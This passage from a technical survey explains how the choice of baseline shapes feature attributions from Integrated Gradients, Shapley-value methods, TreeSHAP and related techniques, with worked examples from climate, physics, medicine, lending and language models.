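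Some small attributions are also informative. The 2025 map contains a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern Pacific, but that region gets little attribution, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore such fluctuations. High latitudes also get little attribution, although they warm a lot. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of global warming.

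DeepSHAP gave almost the same maps as IG whenever the baseline was the same, so the baseline mattered far more than the method. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods that use different baselines. Researchers can make this unfair comparison without noticing, because input times gradient has a built-in baseline of zero.

### A mean state that never occurs

The average of the data looks like a safer choice than zero, but it may be just as unreal. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied this with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

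dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time the state (x, y, z) traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing and then switching unpredictably to the other. The all-zero state is not on this shape, so a system moving around the wings never reaches it.

The mean state has the same defect. The wings are mirror images, so over a long run x and y both average 0, while z averages a positive number. When x and y are exactly 0, their rates of change are 0 and z shrinks towards 0, so a system that starts at the mean state moves towards the all-zero state and never reaches the butterfly. Since each state has only one past and one future, a system on the butterfly can't pass through the mean state either.

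Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly. Because they knew the equations, they could also compute each method's attributions using the true rates of change instead of the network's. When they compared each method's attributions from the network with the same method's attributions from the equations, 90–100% of the signs agreed, and the correlation between the sizes of the attributions was 0.86–0.99, excluding one rule for layer-wise relevance propagation. When one set of attributions came from a method with a built-in baseline and the other from a method with a chosen baseline, only 65–76% of the signs agreed and the correlation fell to 0.19–0.33. Much of the disagreement between methods on this system therefore comes from their definitions, not from errors in the network.

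They then changed the baseline. With the mean state as the baseline, IG treated the two wings roughly alike. With a state at the far edge of the left wing, attributions were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right wing, where the distance from the baseline is greatest. They write that these two baselines differ only in the question being asked. For Shapley values, they also used real states close to the one being explained as baselines. The result resembled the plain gradient, with large attributions where a small push can send the system to the other wing.

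For real weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest the usual conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast or another simulation as the baseline. They also want researchers to report the baseline with every attribution.

### Particle collisions without an empty event

For a physicist searching for a new particle, the obvious comparison is with ordinary collisions that resemble the interesting ones. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, simulated about a million proton collisions. Some produced a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks, and the rest came from ten known processes that leave similar traces. A network with two hidden layers learned to separate the two groups using measurements such as momenta, masses and angles.

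Bardhan and colleagues argue that a vector of zeros is an unnatural baseline for collision data. Some of the measurements cannot be zero, and for an angle that runs from −π to π, zero is a particular direction. No physical collision has zeros for every measurement.

They compared a zero-vector baseline with a set of about 200 ordinary collisions, roughly 20 from each known process, and averaged the IG attributions over the set, much as expected gradients does. One version of the average gave every process equal weight, and another weighted each process by how often it occurs. They then averaged the attributions over 5,000 heavy-quark collisions, ranked the features, and retrained the network on only the highest-ranked ones.

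Features chosen with ordinary collisions as the baseline gave better accuracy than those chosen with zeros until the network had about 15 features. Accuracy levelled off at around 12 features. The weighted average of ordinary collisions did slightly better than the unweighted one. It also gave a lower rank to the masses of some particle jets. These masses hardly help to separate the two kinds of collision, but they appeared in the top five features with both other baselines.

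This is good evidence that attributions computed with averaged baselines identify useful features, but weaker evidence that they describe the original network, because a retrained network can do well with features that the original one did not rely on.

### Heartbeats and brain waves

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) studies a network that recognises seven activities, such as walking and running, from the heartbeats of 54 people with 98.5% accuracy. The paper rejects the zero baseline because no heart produces an electrocardiogram (ECG) of zeros. Cardiologists compare a recording with a normal or resting one, so the paper uses a recording made while sitting as the baseline. Because ECG signals vary over time, the recording and the baseline also have to be aligned.

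The two recordings rarely start at the same point in the heartbeat. Suppose the target has its spike in the third of four samples, (0, 0, 1, 0), and the baseline has it in the second, (0, 1, 0, 0). The differences are (0, −1, 1, 0), so IG can give attributions to two samples although the beats are identical. To prevent this, Getnet and colleagues

1. shift the baseline by every possible amount within one heartbeat,
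2. multiply each shifted version by the target, sample by sample, and add up the products,
3. keep the shift with the largest total, ignoring its sign.

The highest attributions fell near the P and T waves, two low bumps in each beat. Attributions were consistently low for the QRS complex, the tall spike as the main chambers contract. Getnet and colleagues explain this by the spike's resistance to exercise and movement. The choice of baseline probably contributes too. Tall spikes dominate the sum in step 2, so the procedure tends to line up spike with spike, which leaves little difference between the input and the baseline for IG to multiply by. A low attribution then means that the spike looks much as it does at rest, and the network's output might still depend on it. The paper doesn't compare the resting baseline numerically with a zero baseline, so the case for the resting baseline depends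 on its medical meaning.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, compared two baselines using electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, from 70 people with major depression and 70 without. A network classified the participants with an average accuracy of 91%. They ranked the 19 recording channels by IG attribution, once with a baseline of zeros and once with random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. The rankings were largely the same.

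This stability is less reassuring than it sounds. The paper describes the zero baseline as a complete absence of signal, but the researchers had standardised each channel, so zero was the average signal and the noise varied around the same value. They also averaged the sizes of the attributions over time, which can hide differences within a recording. (Elsewhere the paper calls the second baseline "subject-specific", which doesn't fit the description of the noise.)

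The same study includes the kind of unfair comparison that Mamalakis and colleagues warn about. The channel rankings from IG and Grad-CAM had a correlation of 0.93, while DeepSHAP's correlations with the other methods were only 0.36 to 0.44. Šarčević and Frid attribute this to the methods' different assumptions. But DeepSHAP used 40 real training segments as its baselines, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the method and how much from the baseline.

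### Tables of mixed measurements

Zero can mean something different in each column of a table. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a categorical feature coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is simply one of the categories.

One study tested six types of baseline with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. Each test replaced the features ranked highest with random noise and measured how much the classifier's performance dropped. No baseline was best in every case. Averages over training examples, Gaussian noise around the input, a constant and a blurred copy of the input often did well. Uniform noise and the example most distant from the input generally did worse, perhaps because they produce combinations of values unlike those in the data.

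Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, so a constant baseline of zero was the mean for those columns. Its success therefore doesn't show that raw zeros are safe. Uniform noise did poorly on these data but well on photographs, where pixels at least share one scale.

### An undecided input or a chosen contrast

Some researchers think a baseline should be neutral, meaning an input for which the model's output favors no outcome, while others think it should be whatever the user wants to compare the prediction with.

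Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, defend the neutral view. They place the baseline on the decision threshold, because people often act on a model only when its output crosses one. If a clinic raises an alarm at a risk of 20, the attributions for the patient with a risk of 43 add up to 23, the amount by which the patient exceeds the alarm level. A clinician can use that number directly, which is an advantage over a comparison with an arbitrary input.

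Like Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, this one is not unique, because infinitely many inputs lie on the threshold:

| Baseline with a risk of 20 | Attribution of sugar | Attribution of pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar 60, pressure 120 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Sugar 90, pressure 160 | 40 | −17 | 23 |
| Sugar 60.8, pressure 123.3 (nearest to the patient) | 21.6 | 1.4 | 23 |

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by treating the features equally. They set every feature that raises the score to the same percentile of the data, say the 60th, and every feature that lowers it to 100 minus that percentile, the 40th. As the percentile rises from 0 to 100, the score of a network without hidden layers increases continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it must reach the threshold somewhere. The method works only if each feature always pushes the score in the same direction, and blood sugar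 does not. For networks with hidden layers, they repeat the search backwards from unit to unit, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

In their tests on 100 artificial datasets and a table of credit-card defaults, only the neutral baseline made the classifier's confidence fall steadily to zero as they removed features. This is partly by construction, because the classifier's confidence is zero at the neutral baseline. When they retrained the classifier without the top-ranked features, training examples worked best as baselines on the artificial data, and the neutral baseline worked best on the credit-card data.

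In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a baseline that lies on the decision threshold, within the range of the data, and as close as possible to the input. They prefer the nearest point because a longer path may cross the threshold several times and mix gradients from unrelated regions. Their algorithm finds points on the threshold by starting from an example and moving towards random examples of whichever class currently has the lower predicted probability, with steps that shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. They tested it only on artificial data with two classes.

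The nearest point has a serious drawback that is easiest to see in a linear model with weights w. The shortest route to the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so

attribution of feature i = (score − threshold) · w_i² / (w_1² + … + w_d²)

Every patient then gets the same percentages, and no feature counts against the decision. Morasso and colleagues see the uniform sign as a benefit. They advise reading the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately to recover the direction of each effect. The nearest point also depends on the units. If the clinic records blood sugar in millimoles per litre, which makes the numbers about 18 times smaller, the attribution of blood pressure in the last row falls from 1.4 to almost 0.

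On the contrast view, the user chooses the baseline, as in the climate and collision studies. This method needs no search and works for predictions without a threshold, such as a temperature, which Izzo and colleagues leave to future work. However, features with the same value in the input and the baseline receive no attribution. If the patient's blood sugar is 50 and a doctor compares the patient with other people at that level, the explanation omits blood sugar. Whoever chooses the baseline also has power over the explanation, as when a lender picks the reference group for a refused applicant.

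Mamalakis and colleagues recommend several baselines for predicting a quantity, but think one uninformative baseline should be enough for classification, because the classes already provide a comparison. This isn't entirely convincing. A doctor may want to know why the alarm went off today and not yesterday, and comparing the classes "alarm" and "no alarm" doesn't take yesterday's readings into account.

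Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue against starting from a desired output. They consider it almost impossible to work back from an output to a suitable input, so they choose the input first and accept whatever output it gives. For images they defend an all-black baseline because, they argue, people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, which start at 0. They acknowledge that an object detector still reports boxes and class scores for a black image, and they treat those as the baseline outputs. The searches by Izzo, Morasso and their colleagues show that an input with a given output can be found, at least for small networks. Finding a meaningful one is harder, so Cui and Fan's objection has some merit. However, their argument for black pixels does not justify a baseline of zero for blood sugar.

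The two views agree when the contrast the user wants is also neutral for the model. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, aim for this by using a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline. It must contain almost no evidence of the disease according to the network, look medically plausible and stay close to the original. "Neutral" can still mean two things, because a healthy scan should get a confident "no disease", whereas a baseline in Izzo and colleagues' sense leaves the network undecided. In the blood-sugar example, the healthy values have a risk of 0 and the alarm level is 20, so the two explanations differ by 20 points.

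Geiger and colleagues' healthy baselines are most useful when the disease shows up as the absence of a normal feature. In some disorders of the gullet, a pressure recording lacks the normal wave of contractions. A low-pressure baseline matches the diseased part of the recording, so the attribution vanishes where a doctor should look. A healthy baseline contains the missing wave, so the diseased part differs from it. The researchers generated these baselines with two kinds of image-generating network. On three medical datasets, the generated baselines gave more accurate attribution maps than zeros, ones, blurring, noise or an average over 50 training examples.

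They also prove that if the healthy version differs from the scan only where the disease is, all the attribution falls on the disease. This follows from the missingness rule and would hold for any network, so the map can hide a network's reliance on something else. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung on an X-ray mainly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If the healthy version keeps the drain, the drain gets no attribution and the map highlights only the lung. The only warning would be that the network still gives the supposedly healthy image a high disease score, so anyone using such a baseline should check its score first.

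## Loan scores from tree ensembles, where the gradient is zero

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the main factors behind the decision. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that feature attribution can supply these factors. But lenders often score applicants with decision trees instead of neural networks, and the gradient methods fail on trees.

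A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums the outputs of all the trees.

Two small trees are enough to show the problem. With income in thousands of dollars, let the score be

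f = 10·[income > 30] + 5·[income > 50 and age > 40]

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. (The score is invented, and US law limits how lenders may use age.) The thresholds divide all possible applicants into boxes, and the score is constant within each box:

| | Income up to 30 | Income 30 to 50 | Income above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age above 40 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Age up to 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

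An applicant aged 45 with an income of 60 scores 15. A slightly higher income or age leaves the score at 15, so the gradient is (0, 0), as it is inside every box. The gradient doesn't exist at a threshold where the score jumps. For example, raising income from 29.99 to 30.01 adds 10 points, a rate of 500 points per thousand dollars, and the rate grows without limit as the step shrinks.

Saliency maps, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients (IG) therefore all return (0, 0). With a baseline of (20, 30), where the score is 0, IG's attributions should add up to 15. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the theorem behind IG's completeness also covers continuous functions made of differentiable pieces, but a tree isn't continuous. Its score jumps at isolated points on the path, which contribute nothing to the integral, so using more steps doesn't help.

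### Crediting the jumps

We can see how to repair IG by replacing a jump with a steep ramp. From the baseline (20, 30), income rises by 40 along the path. Suppose the score rises its first 10 points over an income range of width w. The gradient on this ramp is 10/w, and the ramp covers a fraction w/40 of the path, so the average gradient is 10/40 = 0.25. IG therefore attributes 40·0.25 = 10 points to income. Because w cancels, the attribution is the same however steep the ramp is.

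This suggests that for trees we can follow the straight line from baseline to input and credit each jump in the score to the feature whose threshold the line crosses. From (20, 30), income passes 30 a quarter of the way along, and the score jumps by 10. Age passes 40 two thirds of the way along, but income is still only about 47, so the score doesn't change. Income passes 50 three quarters of the way along, and the score jumps by 5, so income gets credit for all 15 points.

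From (40, 30), where the score is already 10, the order is reversed. Income passes 50 halfway along the path, when age is 37.5, and the score doesn't change. Age then passes 40 and gets the remaining 5 points.

| Attributions to (income, age) | Baseline (20, 30) | Baseline (40, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Jump rule | (15, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Shapley value | (12.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
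| Change in score | 15 | 5 |

The last 5 points require both a high income and an age above 40. The Shapley value splits them equally, while the jump rule gives them all to the feature that crosses its threshold last.

To explain a refusal, the lender can reverse the comparison and use the successful applicant as the baseline. Suppose it approves scores above 12 and refuses the applicant at (40, 30), who scores 5 points lower than the successful applicant at (60, 45). The jump rule attributes all 5 points to age, while the Shapley value attributes 2.5 each to income and age.

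### Generalized Integrated Gradients

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, developed the jump rule into a full method, GIG. They worked for ZestFinance, a company that sold credit models, and their paper lists two patent applications on explaining such models. GIG takes these steps:

1. List the thresholds in all the trees.
2. Find the points where the straight line crosses them.
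3. Credit each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses.
4. Between jumps, apply ordinary IG to any part of the model that changes smoothly.

GIG gives exactly the attributions in the table for both baselines above. The simple rule needs extending only when the line crosses several thresholds at the same point. From (40, 35), for example, income reaches 50 just as age reaches 40. GIG then compares the scores in the four boxes around that corner (10, 10, 10 and 15) and divides the jump of 5 using the Shapley formula, which gives each feature 2.5.

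Merrill and colleagues found that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved such corners. Paths that pass near a corner can still matter, because a small change in the baseline can reverse the explanation. If the baseline's age is 34, age crosses last and gets all 5 points, but if it is 36, income crosses last and gets them instead. In practice, analysts average the attributions over many baselines, which reduces the effect of these reversals.

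GIG is most useful when the trees' output is processed further. A lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applicants, for example, may convert each score into a percentile rank. Suppose scores of 0, 10 and 15 correspond to the 20th, 60th and 90th percentiles. Starting from (20, 30), income then gets 40 percentile points for the first jump and 30 for the second. An analyst can't get these numbers by explaining each tree separately and adding the results, because the conversion isn't linear. GIG only has to compare the ranks just before and after each jump.

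Merrill and colleagues argue that GIG is the only method that satisfies an extended list of axioms. The added axioms include requirements that the attributions depend only on the model's behaviour close to the path and that they change sign when the input and baseline are swapped. However, their proof relies on earlier work for the uniqueness of IG, including the 2017 argument in which Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn later found gaps. The user also still has to choose the baseline, which in the loan example decides whether income or age gets the credit, although Merrill and colleagues call GIG's attributions objective because the method leaves nothing to choose.

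The experiments give limited support for GIG. In one, boosted trees learned to separate two moon-shaped clouds of points, given a third feature that was either noise, a mixture of noise and the correct answer, or the answer itself. GIG correctly gave this feature none, some or all of the credit, respectively, but most reasonable methods would probably pass this test. In another, the trees were trained to classify points from two overlapping ovals. GIG's attributions fell into three groups, one for each oval and one for the overlap, more clearly than Shapley values did, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

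The third experiment used data on forest cover. Merrill and colleagues trained a forest of 100 decision trees and a neural network, then combined the two with further networks, with and without conversion to ranks. Elevation got the largest attribution in the tree model, and distance to fire points got the largest in the neural network. GIG produced attributions for every combination, so it runs on mixed models, but the experiment had no correct attributions to compare them with.

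### A straight line or one feature at a time

The Shapley value's paths change one feature at a time, while GIG uses a straight line. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, who had co-written the GIG paper a year earlier, prove in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) that the two methods give the same attributions whenever a score is a sum of functions of single features and products of two features. Scores from trees with several questions often don't have this form.

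Ward and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to separate two classes, using 600 points scattered along the diagonal of a square, so the two features rose and fell together. Both methods gave the features nearly equal credit. They then added up to 200 training points from the rest of the square, without changing the baselines. The Shapley value gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second, while GIG changed much less.

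They explain that the Shapley paths run through the corners of the square, where the model had little training data, while the straight line stays near the diagonal. They conclude that straight-line attributions are usually more stable, though they don't call either method better overall. A less worrying interpretation of their result is that the extra points gave the model data in the corners, and the Shapley value changed because the model did.

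A drawback of the straight line is that rescaling a feature can change the attributions. From a baseline of (32, 30), the last 5 points again go to the feature that crosses its threshold last, which is age when income is in dollars but income when its logarithm is used. A tree can make identical predictions on either scale, and the Shapley value is 2.5 for each feature on both. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of the Shapley value.

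### TreeSHAP

The exact Shapley value is usually too slow to compute, but the structure of trees allows a faster algorithm. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this algorithm, TreeSHAP, partly because earlier methods for trees could lower a feature's attribution when the model relied on it more.

They illustrate the fault with two models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B adds 10 whenever there is a cough, and asks about the cough first. An older method, named after Ando Saabas, follows a patient down the tree and credits each question with the resulting change in the average output. For a patient with both symptoms, and equal numbers of training patients in each of the four groups, the attributions are:

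| Method | Model A: fever, cough | Model B: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

The cough matters more in model B, yet its Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, also asked 34 people to divide the credit in model A, and the most popular answer was an equal split. This gives some support to splitting the last 5 points of the loan score equally, although the survey was small and covered only one example.

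A Shapley value requires the model's average output for every combination of known and missing features. To compute this average for one combination, the original TreeSHAP goes down each tree from the root. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way, which the tree already stores.

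Repeating this for every combination would take a number of steps proportional to T·L·2^M, for T trees with up to L leaves and M features. TreeSHAP passes through each tree once, tracking the share of combinations of each size that reaches each branch. This reduces the number of steps to the order of T·L·D², where D is the greatest depth of a tree. With 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor 2^100 becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

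The original version of TreeSHAP is called path-dependent. A later version, called background or interventional, fills in missing features from a set of background examples, which act as baselines. The two can disagree even on the small loan score. Suppose an applicant earns 60 but their age is missing. Half of all applicants are over 40, but among those who earn more than 50 the share is 80%. The second tree splits on age only when income is above 50, so path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the 80% share and calculates an expected 0.8·5 = 4 points from this tree. The background version uses the 50% share among all applicants and calculates 0.5·5 = 2.5 points. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that the background version is more accurate.

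That version is slower because its computation grows with the number of background examples. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) proposes a faster algorithm and estimates that using the whole training set as background would take the standard software several days on a large fraud dataset, even with shallow trees. The software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background examples. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that the path-dependent version remains the most widely used because it is efficient. Some analysts train trees to imitate another kind of model so that they can apply TreeSHAP to the trees.

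### Two trees for one function

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different explanations for two trees that always make the same prediction. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, constructed an example with two features, each of which is either low or high:

| x1 | x2 | Share of training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 33% | 2.03 |
| High | Low | 1% | 2.03 |
| Low | High | 27% | 1 |
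| High | High | 39% | 2 |

One tree asks about x2 first and needs x1 only if x2 is high. The other asks about x1 first and then always about x2. For the 27% of cases with a low x1 and a high x2, the output is 0.74 below the average of 1.74. The two versions of TreeSHAP divide this shortfall as follows:

| Version | Tree | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Asks about x2 first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
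| Path-dependent | Asks about x1 first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Background | Either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

If these were loan applicants, the main reason for a low score would be x1 according to one tree and x2 according to the other. The background version gives the same answer for both, because it uses only the model's outputs. (The figures assume that the background examples match the training data.)

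The example is artificial, but training could plausibly produce either tree. Their first splits separate the data almost equally well by the usual measures, so a slight change in the data could determine which one a lender gets. Someone who has to defend the stated reason for refusing a loan should therefore avoid the path-dependent version.

Filom and colleagues also remove the computational burden of the background version for one kind of ensemble. CatBoost, a popular boosting program, builds symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node of a level. The leaves of such a tree form a complete grid, and the number of training examples in each leaf provides all the information the calculation needs. Their algorithm computes the attributions for each leaf once, using the whole training set as background, and then looks them up for every applicant.

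### Marginal and conditional absence

The background version fills in a missing feature without regard to the known ones, which is called marginal absence. Conditional absence draws the missing value only from people who match the applicant on the known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show what is at stake with a model that recommends people for a job as a mover. It hires every man and no women, and ignores whether an applicant is a good lifter. In the data, 90% of the applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the score is 1 and the average score is 0.9, so the attributions must add up to 0.1:

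| Absence | Being male | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With conditional absence, lifting gets half the credit although the model never uses it, because an applicant who lifts well must be a man. An auditor who saw these numbers could miss that the model selects only by sex.

Marginal absence can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Conditional absence avoids such combinations, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. A researcher who wants to know which facts carry information about repayment may prefer conditional absence. Marginal absence suits a refusal letter better, because the applicant needs to know what the lender's model used.

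Path-dependent TreeSHAP was meant to approximate conditional absence. Filom and colleagues show that in general it matches neither definition, even with unlimited data.

### Scores built from other scores

A bank's model may take as one of its inputs a credit score produced by another company's model. Telling an applicant that the credit score was too low doesn't reveal much. Chen and colleagues designed their extension of DeepSHAP, named G-DeepSHAP in the 2022 version, for such chains of models.

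It passes credit back through each model in proportion:

contribution of a feature = attribution of the credit score in the bank's model × (feature's attribution in the credit model ÷ change in the credit score)

Suppose an applicant's credit score is 30 points below that of a reference applicant, and the bank attributes −6 to this difference when explaining its model's output. The credit company attributes −20 of the −30 points to a missed payment and −10 to a short credit history. The missed payment then gets −6 · (−20/−30) = −4 in the final explanation, and the short history gets −2. Each company can use a method suited to its own model, such as TreeSHAP for trees and DeepLIFT for a network, as long as it satisfies completeness. The companies must exchange attributions and use the same reference applicants, but they can keep their models secret. GIG, by contrast, has to evaluate the whole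 chain of models along the path.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on data about home-equity credit lines. They used boosted trees to simulate a fraud score and a neural network to simulate a credit score, then fed both scores into a bank's model, which also used boosted trees. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores were extremely important. Explaining all three models together showed which features the scores depended on, such as the time since the applicant opened the oldest account and the time since the last late payment. In a test that removed the five features with the highest attributions, the method did about as well as the best general-purpose methods, which need access to every model and took several orders of magnitude longer.

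Like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the method can lose information when effects cancel. If a missed payment lowers the credit score by 30 points and a long history raises it by 30, the score equals the reference score, so it receives no attribution in the bank's model and neither fact appears in the explanation. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't guarantee implementation invariance. For high-stakes decisions they suggest methods that satisfy the axioms, or models simple enough to understand directly, but note that neither may be feasible when several companies keep their models secret.

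### Choosing the reference applicants

With marginal absence, a Shapley value is an average of comparisons with individual reference applicants. Merrick and Taly use this fact to calculate a margin of error for attributions from a sample of references. They also recommend deciding what to compare the applicant with before computing anything.

The applicant at (40, 30), whom the lender refused with a score of 10, shows why the contrast matters. Suppose half of all applicants are at (20, 30) and score 0, and the other half are at (60, 45) and score 15:

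| Reference applicants | Income | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.75 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| Approved applicants only | −2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |

The refused applicant's score is above the average for all applicants, and income counts in the applicant's favour in that comparison. This is true but doesn't explain the refusal. When the applicant is compared with approved applicants, income and age each account for half of the shortfall in the score.

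The size of the attributions also depends on who is in the reference group. Merrick and Taly's second hiring model accepts only men who lift well, so both conditions are equally necessary. When the reference group is all applicants, being male gets an attribution of 0.05 and lifting well gets 0.45, because most applicants are men. When the four combinations of the two features are equally common in the reference group, each feature gets 0.375. Merrick and Taly caution that this uniform reference can give too much weight to kinds of people who rarely appear in the data.

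Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people by traits they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with others in the same group. This may suit a patient who wants to know which habits to change, but it is risky for a lender. If the lender compared women only with other women, the missingness rule would keep sex from appearing as a reason for refusal, even if the model gave women lower scores.

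## Text classifiers and language models, where a word has no zero

We can dim a pixel to zero, but a word is either there or not. Language networks turn text into numbers by splitting it into tokens and looking up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred or more numbers, in a table. Gradient methods treat these numbers as the input features, so one backward pass gives a gradient vector for each token.

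People want one score per token, and there are several ways to get it. Take a token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1):

- Input times gradient adds up the products: 2·0.5 + (−1)·1 = 0.
- The length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm) is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12.
- The mean of the gradient is 0.75.

The token looks irrelevant by one measure and important by another. The length, like a saliency map, has no sign. The mean is a poor measure because it can change when the network's behavior doesn't. If we flip the sign of the first number in every embedding and adjust the next layer to match, the network behaves as before, but the mean falls to 0.25.

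Integrated Gradients (IG) also adds up its terms, using the difference between the token's embedding and a baseline embedding. Completeness still holds for the sum over all tokens. The right choice of baseline embedding is much less clear.

### Trigger words in questions

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. Their baseline set every embedding to zero. The highest-scoring words largely matched rules that people had written by hand, such as "how many" for a number. The attributions also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a numeric answer. They exposed a fault in the network as well, which treated the word "charles" in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

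For a translation network, the baseline set all the embeddings to zero except those of the sentence's start and end markers. Most of the attribution for the German word "morgen" then went to "morning", as it should.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no word has an all-zero embedding, whereas a black image is a valid image. They argue that zero still works as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding stands for a word with no importance. This is plausible for embeddings trained on the task, though they give no measurements. It is less convincing for a general language model, where a word that hardly affects a review's sentiment may matter a lot to its grammar. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in an IG map for a question-answering model and suggests the zero baseline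 as a possible cause.

### Other ways to leave a word out

The padding token is added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Using it as the baseline treats a missing word as blank space after the end of the text. But networks normally ignore padding, so its embedding may have had little training. A padding token in the middle of a sentence is also an unfamiliar input.

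The mask token comes closer to representing a missing word. BERT and similar models are trained to predict words that a mask token has replaced, so the token stands for an unknown word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends it as the baseline for this reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into a requirement that an attribution predict the effects of changes the model was trained to handle, such as masking a token. But models trained only to predict the next token usually have no mask token.

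The unknown token stands for any word outside the vocabulary, so as a baseline it represents a word that is present but unfamiliar. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that it has an advantage over the mask token, because the data used to fine-tune BERT may contain unknown tokens but no mask tokens.

Using the average embedding as the baseline assumes that the missing word could be any word. Like an average photograph, the average embedding may not resemble any of the inputs that went into it, and the network's output for it may differ from the network's average output over real words.

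Using a real sentence as the baseline avoids all these artificial inputs. If the input is "the film was good" and the baseline is "the film was dull", the three shared words get zero attribution and "good" gets the whole difference in score. But the two sentences have to line up token by token. One extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, and IG then compares unrelated words. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that suitable pairs of prompts are often hard to construct for mistakes that models make in real use.

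### A path that stays near words

Even with a good baseline, IG's path is unnatural for text. While the point halfway between a photograph and black is a darker photograph, the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token usually doesn't correspond to any word, and the network has never had to process anything like it.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word in the text, their method (DIG)

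1. finds the words with the nearest embeddings,
2. picks one of them as an anchor,
3. corrects any number in the anchor's embedding that doesn't lie between the current word and the baseline,
4. repeats the search from the anchor until it has enough points.

Suppose the current word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the anchor, which is a real word, is at (3, 2.5). DIG keeps the anchor's first coordinate because 3 is between 0 and 4, but it has to change the second because 2.5 is not between 0 and 2. With ten steps, it replaces 2.5 with the value one tenth of the way from 2 to 0, which is 1.8. The path therefore goes through (3, 1.8), which is 0.7 from the anchor. The straight line from the current word to the baseline comes no closer to the anchor than 0.89. DIG then multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds up the results.

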